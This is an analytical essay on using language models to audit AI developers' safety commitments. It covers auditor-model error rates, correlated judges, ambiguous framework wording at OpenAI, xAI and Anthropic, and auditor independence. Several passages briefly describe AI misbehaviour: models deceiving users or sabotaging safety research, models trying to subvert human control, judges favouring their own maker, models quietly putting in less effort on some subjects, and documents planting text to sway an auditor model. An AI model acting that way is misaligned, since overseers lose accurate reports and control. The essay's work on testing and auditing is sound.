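Simpson and colleagues had a commercial reason to look for such failures, because they work for Aethis, whose product uses a language model to write out the rules and ordinary software to apply them. Still, *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports similar benefits from explicit rule logic. It checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 guidelines, detected more non-compliance than a model working from the policy text, and gave nearly the same decisions on repeated runs. For a framework with nested conditions, a person could check the encoded rule once and let software apply it to every release.

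### Reading too much into the evidence

A language model auditor can easily mistake a document's silence about a commitment for evidence of a breach. *LLMpedia* (2026), which used a model to check facts, describes a simple judge as confusing "does not mention" with "refutes". To fix this, it used a strict rule, with three worked examples, that only an explicit contradictory statement can refute a claim. The closest measured example for an audit is Panda's test, in which most models reported errors in financial statements that were correct but simplified. Nobody appears to have measured this error on safety commitments.

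The opposite mistake is to treat a promise as proof that it was kept. A developer might write in its framework that it tests every model before release, and an auditor model might quote that sentence as evidence that the tests took place. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens either. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set a standard that would prevent this mistake. They count a claim that every action followed a policy as supported only if the records cover every action and each one conforms. If the records have a gap and show no violation, the claim is undecidable and the audit names the missing record.

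Software could enforce part of this standard by labelling each document as a promise or a report, then rejecting any verdict of "kept" that rests only on promises, but it could not verify whether a report was true.

Models sometimes invent evidence. In *PrivAudit* (2026), models that scored privacy policies made up ways for users to opt out and added legal claims that the policies did not support. A real quotation that fails to support the verdict is harder to catch. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) points out that a report can make correct claims about a passage and still cite invalid evidence. The hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools count this error together with plainly false answers, and there seems to be no separate figure for audits.

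### Leniency and unstable verdicts

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. These models are now old, but five of the ten models that Marino and colleagues tested on the EU AI Act were also lenient.

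Some newer systems tend to flag too much instead. One example is Claude Opus 4.8, which Voboril (2026) used in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* to check 11 loan applications at the Austrian bank Erste against 36 rules. The model found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that staff already knew about, and some that they had missed. Whether a system flags too much or too little evidently depends on the task, the model and the instructions, so an auditor has to measure it each time.

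In one of the two exceptions that the model missed, the application listed conditions from a previous loan, and the model could not tell whether they applied to the new one. A safety audit could present a similar problem, because a system card can include test results for an earlier model.

The same model can also give different verdicts on the same evidence. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 compared chatbot answers and gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small models on compliance questions and found that changing the order of the questions reduced the models' agreement with the correct labels by up to 25 percentage points.

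A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong, as the 70 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6 show. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable judgements but often favoured an answer because of its position.

### Why rare breaches make false alarms costly

Suppose an audit consists of 400 checks, of which 20 involve real breaches and 380 kept obligations. These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows how often developers break their commitments. The table compares three auditor models. The third has roughly the error rates that Jain and colleagues found.

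| Auditor model | Real breaches reported | False breaches reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of breaches, wrongly flags 5% of kept obligations | 18 | 19 | 49% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | About 4 | About 83% |
| Catches 25%, wrongly flags 4% | 5 | About 15 | About 25% |

Half of the breaches the first model reported would be false, even though it was right in about 95% of all checks. Reducing false flags to 1% helps a great deal because kept obligations outnumber broken ones 19 to 1.

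A person could review all 37 of the first model's accusations and reject the 19 false ones. The two missed breaches are harder to find, because they are among 363 verdicts of "kept". A random spot check of 45 of those verdicts would find at least one missed breach only about 23% of the time. A targeted review like Zhu's would make more sense.

Voboril's test was almost the same size, with 396 checks. The model gave a verdict other than "compliant" in 106, some of which repeated the same finding under related rules. Experts examined only selected findings, so the precision is unknown, but the 106 verdicts suggest how much a cautious auditor model could leave for people to review.

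### What a vote among models adds

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. All three are right in 72.9% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 24.3%. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time, so using three judges triples the cost without improving accuracy.

Current models are somewhere in between, and often closer to the second case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, but these three reached 93.3%. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

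The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the correlation. The three models are therefore equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, which is close to the judgement an auditor model has to make. The panel was worth about two independent votes, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared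 with 90.5% for the best model alone. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

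Disagreement among models is still useful. When Jain and colleagues treated feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 models rejected it, they caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote. Dussert proposes calling in a person whenever the judges disagree. That seems better than a vote, as long as nobody treats the models' agreement as proof that they are right.

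### Which safeguards help

Requiring the model to quote its evidence is probably the easiest safeguard. Software can then check that each quotation appears in the version of the document in force, which can catch invented evidence and some outdated evidence. A person still has to read the quotations behind any accusation.

Auditors should also let the model abstain. *PrivAudit* told models to answer "Not mentioned" when they were uncertain, and *LLMpedia* offered an "insufficient" verdict. But models may still fail to abstain when they should. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in one fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also concludes that models underuse such verdicts even when their instructions allow them. An auditor therefore has to test the model on cases where "no public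 evidence" or "undecidable from the wording" is the right answer.

Calibration means measuring a model's error rates on cases that people have labelled, then correcting for them. In the illustrative audit, the first model reported 37 breaches. If that model is known to catch 90% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of kept obligations, the true number is (37 − 20) / 0.85 = 20, where the 20 subtracted is 5% of all the obligations and 0.85 is 0.90 − 0.05. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid, and their largest error was 1.2 percentage points.

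This correction works for totals but not for individual verdicts. It could support a claim that developers broke about 5% of their commitments, but it wouldn't show which of the 37 accusations were true. It also assumes that the error rates are the same for every developer, which may not hold if one company writes much less clearly than another.

Other tests check whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators, with some allowance for its lower cost. *LEXam* (2025) applied this test to law exam grading, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against every annotator.

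That test requires the same people to label every item, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not. It needs at least three human labels per item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks that disagreement does not rise by more than a small margin, normally 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best instructions for each.

A small organisation could afford the test, since about 100 items are often enough. But if 5% of commitments were broken, a random sample of 100 checks would contain only about five breaches, so passing would be weak evidence that the model can find breaches. The auditor would need to add more of them to the sample.

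*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to document all this, with 45 questions on five cards covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the results. An auditor would record the model's version and date of access, the full instructions, how people validated the criteria, and what harm a wrong result could cause. The researchers recommend a small pilot that includes random and difficult cases, and warn against assuming that a judge validated on one task will work on another.

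The cards would be useful mainly for letting a developer or another auditor see how someone reached a verdict and rerun the check. They don't make any verdict more accurate, and Chehbouni and colleagues don't measure whether people who use them make fewer errors.

Human review is the last safeguard before an accusation. It works best if reviewers see the commitment and the evidence before the model's verdict, because a fluent explanation may otherwise persuade them.

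### What a good test set would contain

There seems to be no public test set of past safety commitments with known outcomes. Each case would need the exact wording of the commitment, the version in force when the trigger occurred, and every document public on the date of the verdict. *NitiBench+* recommends much the same for legal tests, including releasing the full collection with its old versions so that others can repeat the test and check the answers.

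The outcomes are harder to obtain, because to label a commitment about internal conduct as kept or broken, the test's makers would need evidence beyond the developer's claims, such as a regulator's finding, an admission by the company or an auditor's access to its records. No such evidence has yet settled the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers. The test's makers could still use the dispute to check whether a model correctly answers "no public evidence", provided that people had first searched thoroughly.

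At least three people should label each case independently, and the test set should keep their disagreements, which a majority label would hide.

The test also needs matched cases that show whether a model is relying on shortcuts. Shah and colleagues asked about the same document before and after it was replaced, and included older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A safety test set could apply the same check before and after a framework revision, or include two releases that differ only in whether an exception applies.

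Test cases about silence need particular care because *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that how researchers construct them determines what the test measures. If researchers remove all the evidence, a model only has to notice that it has nothing to read. A harder and more realistic case would include a long system card that discusses the relevant risk but never mentions the promised step.

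Running each case twice would help identify the cause of errors. In the first run, the model would search for the evidence itself, and in the second it would receive the right documents. A model that fails only the first run struggles to find evidence, while one that fails both probably struggles to judge it.

The test set would have to be fairly large. If a model catches 18 of 20 breaches, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. There are probably too few confirmed breaches to reach 100, so the test's makers would have to create some by altering real documents, and report those results separately. Models may have learned about well-known disputes in training, so some of the real cases should be recent ones that the press did not cover.

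## Can developers draft commitments that a machine auditor will pass?

Even an auditor model that made none of these mistakes would have to work with the developer's wording. A developer can word a commitment so that almost no conduct would break it, without saying anything false. It can also write the evidence, such as a system card, with the auditor's questions in mind. Some vague wording is deliberate and some reflects honest uncertainty about a technology that changes every few months, and the text alone rarely shows which.

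### How wording can defeat an audit

The simplest way to draft a commitment that will pass is to use a verb that doesn't bind the developer. In the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for SB 53, OpenAI says that its risk assessment process "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle. Nothing OpenAI does could violate that statement. An auditor should leave it out, because a verdict of "kept" would credit OpenAI with a promise it did not make.

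A discretion clause contains a real promise but lets the company decide when it applies. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". To check the new clause, an auditor would have to judge how similar the two companies' models are, and outsiders seldom have the evidence to do so.

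Undefined thresholds cause a related problem. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, so it could end a halt by writing one.

The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI accepted real delays, so this doesn't look like evasion. But outsiders could check only that it had described safeguards, not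 that these met a standard fixed in advance.

A developer can also spread its promises over several documents or change them quietly. The auditor may then check a promise that the developer has withdrawn, or miss one that still applies. Zhu found that developers left 30% of material changes out of their own summaries, which suggests that quiet changes are common, whatever the motive.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" rule

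OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that those safeguards are required only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

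The disputed rule is in a table in the Preparedness Framework, with columns that define the High level, describe the risks, and list the required safeguards. The last column requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI relies on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in the risk column, where the company explains that a model with both capabilities could get around its controls.

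The critics' reading is more natural, because the column of requirements contains no condition about autonomy. Another table in the framework also supports their reading. In it, OpenAI separately requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. The cybersecurity rule would add little to that requirement if it also depended on autonomy.

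OpenAI can answer that readers should take each row as a whole, since a safeguard exists to address the risk described beside it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's blog post from April 2025, long before the dispute, gives the same reading as the critics but adds "probably". Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler later concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed and accused OpenAI of calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan.

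The wording is more disputed than the facts. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it would show that its protections are sufficient. It also acknowledges that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The card also mentions that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to take on trust, though it doesn't prove the model could act without direction.

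An auditor should use the April 2025 text, because OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the same release that the clarification excused. The commitment looks broken on the critics' reading, provided that internal use was large-scale. On OpenAI's reading, the closest verdict is "no public evidence", because nobody outside the company can establish whether the model had the autonomy in question. Neither reading supports a clear verdict of "kept". If the audit allows only one verdict, it should be "undecidable from the wording", with a note that the critics have the stronger argument.

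The system card contains both the evidence and the company's preferred interpretation of its framework, so an auditor model that retrieves both may adopt that interpretation without checking it against the older framework text. A person should therefore decide what the framework requires from its text alone, before the model sees the system card.

The episode does not look like deliberate evasion, because OpenAI disclosed the weakness in its monitoring and the gap in its tests, which a company trying to hide a breach would probably not do. But the Midas Project has a fair point that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI promised in February to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, and in August it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework.

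### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's first framework, a draft from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, so there was little in it to break. The fuller version arrived that August, six months after the company's own deadline. It contained the rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%.

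xAI's justification, as Gallagher reports it, was that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this. A test of whether a chatbot lies under pressure may reveal little about a program that mostly edits code, and xAI may have written the rule with general assistants in mind. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

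The timing counts against xAI. It published the rule a week before the release, when it presumably knew a coding model was coming, and could have written the exception into the text. Unless the framework contains an exception that Gallagher does not mention, the verdict is "broken". Gallagher works for the group that made the allegation, so an auditor should confirm the wording and the score in xAI's documents before publishing that verdict.

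The case also shows that a numerical limit is useful, because with the test and limit fixed, the only dispute is about which models the rule covers. But a numerical limit also gives the developer a target. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the share of lies. The model may have been more honest than the earlier one. But on a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 49% would have a margin of error of about three points, so passing by one point is weak evidence that the model's true rate of lying is below half.

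### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's case involves no alleged breach. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

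Gallagher complains that the detailed promises have no legal force and the legally binding ones are vague. The arrangement may also weaken SB 53's requirement that a developer publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic could weaken the voluntary policy without having to publish a justification.

Anthropic's public defence concerns the pause pledge. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky's point that the old policy put pressure on capability assessments is a second reason for the change. The separate legal document is also defensible, because a company that faces penalties for breaking a promise has good reason to put only firm promises in the binding text and keep experimental ones where it can revise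 them. OpenAI also has two documents.

Version 3.0 looks like an open revision, since Anthropic gave it a new version number and people involved explained the reasons. An auditor should report it as a weakening, not a breach. Comparing the voluntary policy with the binding one requires a different check, which suits a language model well. The model would extract the obligations from both documents and list every promise in the voluntary policy that has no counterpart in the binding one. Readers could use that list to judge Gallagher's claim.

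Across the three cases, dates are a better guide to good faith than tone. A company is probably revising honestly if it changes or explains a rule before the event the rule covers, keeps the old text available and gives its reasons. An exception that first appears alongside the release it permits is more suspect, though a drafting error could produce the same pattern.

### Writing for machine readers

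The best evidence that companies adapt their writing to software comes from finance. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied 324,607 annual and quarterly reports that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission up to 2016. They estimated how many machines would read a company's next report by counting machine downloads of its recent reports. They classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. By 2016, machines accounted for 78% of all downloads.

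In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors widely adopted it in their software. The researchers found that companies with many machine readers and companies with few had followed similar trends until then, but that those with many cut back more on the listed words afterwards. Each additional standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with about one fewer listed word per 1,000, compared with an average of about 16. There was no such fall for words on an older, general-purpose list. The words that companies dropped most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "alleged".

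Companies also made their reports easier for software to process, for instance by formatting tables so that programs could extract the numbers. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Such changes are harmless and would help an auditor.

The effect on wording is small, and the measure of readership is rough because a download doesn't prove that software analysed the file. Another change around 2011 could also explain part of the result. But Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern after Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. Companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that a version of BERT classed as negative. This makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one word list.

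The fall in negative words was smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, which suggests that legal liability restrains this kind of drafting. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance might have a similar effect.

An auditor model that has to quote evidence for a specific obligation should be harder to pass than a word counter, but a developer could still run likely auditor models on a draft and revise it until it passes. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that some companies already test draft disclosures on software, and AI developers would find this especially easy. Developers can also buy drafting advice. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) recommends consistent names, specific descriptions of risks and numbers tied to claims, all of which would make a truthful document easier to audit.

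Writing documentation that suits an assessor could take little effort. Marino and colleagues used a small, cheap model to generate the documentation excerpts for their test, and steered a third of them towards compliance with the EU AI Act. A developer could use the same technique to expand a thin but true account until it covers every item on a scoring rubric. A document can also contain text meant to influence the model that reads it.

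### What an auditor can do about it

One response is to publish a score for how clearly people can tell whether each promise has been kept. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. An auditor could score a promise by inventing a few situations, asking several people to apply the wording to each, and recording how often they agree. For OpenAI's cybersecurity rule, one situation would be a High-rated model in wide internal use without long-range autonomy. Trying this in April 2025 would probably have revealed the problem ten months before the release.

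Language models could do a first round, but they share errors, so their agreement would not prove that the wording is clear. The score should appear beside the verdicts, as in this invented comparison.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 40 | 40 |
| Decidable promises | 10 (25%) | 36 (90%) |
| Decidable promises kept | 10 (100%) | 33 (92%) |

Company B has kept more than three times as many checkable promises as Company A, but without the second row Company A looks better because it has kept all of its checkable promises. The score doesn't measure how much a promise requires, and a clear promise can require very little. xAI's rule would allow the release of a model that lies 49% of the time, which many people would think is not honest enough.

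Comparing versions of a document is mostly automated and catches withdrawn promises and quiet edits, but it also flags irrelevant changes. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's governance framework when only a featured article on the web page had changed. Someone has to remove such entries, then judge whether each real change weakens a commitment.

Keeping part of the rubric private should make tailoring harder. Cao and colleagues' main result supports this, since companies began to avoid the listed words only after the list became public. But a company can't contest criteria it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't rerun an audit without the full rubric. A reasonable compromise is to publish in advance how each promise will be interpreted, withhold the exact instructions and the choice of models until the verdicts are out, and change them for the next round. Developers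 would still learn something from each round, so this would slow tailoring but not prevent it.

### Who should write the standards?

None of these measures would make a weak promise stronger. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, has described SB 53's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. On this view, a fast, accurate machine auditor of such plans would mostly produce reassuring verdicts.

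Auditing could even make the standards worse, because the better auditors become at catching broken promises, the more a cautious lawyer will prefer vague ones. xAI's rule was precise enough for critics to point to a breach within days of its publication, while a company can't breach a sentence like OpenAI's "may take place". Publishing decidability scores would offset this only if customers, investors or regulators paid attention to them.

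In Gallagher's summary, Dean Ball favours flexible standards and wants technologists to take the lead because the technology changes too fast for legislators. Events at OpenAI partly support this. In February 2026 the company still had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and by September it had a model at its highest level of cyber capability. A legislature that had fixed the tests and thresholds in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong ones. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, so he and Ball disagree mainly about whether the companies should.

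Ball's argument is weaker against rules about how commitments are written. A regulator could require companies to state each promise's trigger, its deadline and the evidence that would show compliance, and to announce exceptions before relying on them. It could do this without predicting what AI will be able to do. These requirements would have helped with OpenAI's rule and xAI's exception, but a company could still meet them with clear promises that commit it to very little.

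Gallagher would leave the substance to an independent board, like the one that writes accounting standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature could, but they would need protection from the influence of the companies that pay them, since a developer free to choose among them might pick the most lenient.

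## Who could run such an audit independently, and who would act on it?

An auditor paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. An automated audit can create a similar conflict, because an auditor who wants the most accurate tool may have to rent it from a company under audit. The most capable language models come from companies with safety commitments of their own. For example, Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the most workpapers correctly in the tests by Huang and colleagues, comes from Anthropic.

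Wan and colleagues used an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, to gather evidence on Anthropic for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The results show no obvious favouritism, since the agent fell short of the human researchers as often for Anthropic as for DeepSeek. But Wan and colleagues did not give the same task to an agent built on another company's model, so they could not have detected a small bias.

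### Do models favour their own maker?

Research on this kind of bias has mostly examined whether models favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by people or other models. The better a model became at this through extra training, the more it favoured its own text. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

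A model that reviews its own draft verdicts might approve too many of them, so a person or a different model should review them. A model might also judge a system card too leniently if it had helped write the card.

A model might also favour the company that made it, though there is less evidence on this. In the *SpecEval* tests, scores changed little when judges from three companies replaced each developer's own model, which suggests that any favouritism was small. But those judges were rating chatbot answers, and nobody seems to have measured whether a model is more lenient about its own maker's safety documents.

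An auditor could test whether a model favours its own maker by swapping the company names in a set of passages and seeing whether the verdicts change. The auditor could also compare models from different developers. Suppose a Claude model reports breaches in 5 of 100 checks on Anthropic and 10 of 100 on OpenAI, while a GPT model reports 9 and 6. Each model reports fewer breaches by its own maker than the other model does, so a person should read the checks on which they disagree. With 100 checks per company, differences this small could also be due to chance.

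A model might also put less effort into some subjects than others without reporting it. A cursory search can produce the same answer as a thorough one that finds nothing. The auditor should therefore check the search log instead of relying on the model's account of its effort, and should include some documents with known answers. The auditor could also give the model the same compliance check twice, once about an AI developer and once about a carmaker, for example.

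### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it guards against | Cost in accuracy or control |
|---|---|---|
| Models from several makers | One maker's bias deciding the verdict | Higher fees for a small gain in accuracy, and one badly biased model can spoil a vote |
| An open-weight model on the auditor's own computers | The maker changing the model or seeing the audit | Often lower accuracy, and the auditor has to run the system |
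| A fixed version | Unannounced changes between audits | The auditor forgoes improvements, and the maker can retire a version it hosts |
| Hidden company names | Favouring or punishing a known company | Harder to match evidence to the right model, and no help with searching |
| Published prompts | Instructions that favour one side | Developers can draft documents to pass |

Models from different developers share many errors, so using several in an audit helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A mixed panel can still expose bias towards a particular developer, which auditors can't detect with only one model. Excluding a developer's own model from its audit leaves its rivals' models, which might be biased against it.

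Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the auditor the most control. The maker can't alter a downloaded copy, cut off access to it or learn which promises the auditor is checking. But there is still a conflict of interest if the maker is one of the companies being audited. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have all released open-weight models, and the Future of Life Institute grades all three companies. Open models can also be less accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a panel that included weaker open models did worse than three leading models.

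Hiding company names works only for the judging step, because searching for a company's documents requires knowing which company it is. Even in that step, a phrase like "Preparedness Framework" identifies OpenAI. Replacing every such phrase with a neutral label can remove the details that show which version of a model a test covered.

A sensible audit would combine some of these options. A hosted model could do the searching, where accuracy matters most and people can check the log. Two models from different makers, at least one open-weight, could then judge the passages separately with the names removed. A person would read every disagreement and every reported breach. This would miss errors that both models make, so the auditor would also need to spot-check verdicts on which they agree.

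### Paying for an independent auditor

Running the models is a small part of the budget. If each check cost as much as one of Opus 5.5's audit workpapers ($3.30), 400 checks by each of three models would cost about $4,000. This estimate is rough because searching the web may cost more than reading a fixed set of files. Still, a small nonprofit could pay the normal price and not depend on favours from the models' makers. Human reviewers would cost much more, and audits that require access to a company's records cost even more.

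In American financial auditing, the company under audit pays the auditor, so the law limits their relationship in other ways. Auditors may not own shares in a client or keep its books. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and a firm generally can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the past year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms.

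The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage works, wants comparable rules for AI. In the AVERI-led report on frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between developers and audit roles, in either direction. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. The report also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, though the government would have the final say on its standards. This body could also keep a private set of test cases for auditor models.

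AVERI can't impose any of this. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations now assessing OpenAI, are among the report's co-authors, so prospective auditors helped draft rules for their own profession. Their experience is useful, but their role in drafting the rules is a good reason for someone else to approve them.

### The terms for outside assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set out the terms on which outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but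 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The table compares two of METR's assessments of Anthropic with two of the pilots at OpenAI. Details of METR's assessments come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and from a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Details of the pilots come from the assessors' announcements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

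| Assessment | Scale | Subject | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, misalignment review | Three authors, one internal report | Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR on Anthropic, research speed | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | How much AI accelerates Anthropic's research | Redaction |
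| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Redaction and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Redaction and requests for delay |

None of these is an audit of a developer's commitments as a whole. METR came closest with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of the August report on AI doing AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could not settle this even with extensive private data, so better access won't turn every finding of "no public evidence" into a firm verdict.

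Access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. The public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said an overall speed-up above 2 was plausible. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't clearly false. But an auditor model that read only the public report would have treated it as settled that the speed-up was below 2, even though the private estimate was close to 2.

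Redaction limits how well readers can check such findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible for details of how it trains models. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and say whether its findings depended on them. That is much better than silent redaction, but outsiders still can't rerun the analysis. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

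Anthropic also kept some control over the scope. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. A developer that had promised a minimum share for safety could drop the same check to avoid a verdict on whether it kept that promise.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it accepted free use of AI models, mostly to analyse data. These were probably Anthropic's models, which would mean METR used the company's own software to assess it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR probably depends on Anthropic more for continued access than for money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It acknowledges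 that criticising redactions could put that access at risk.

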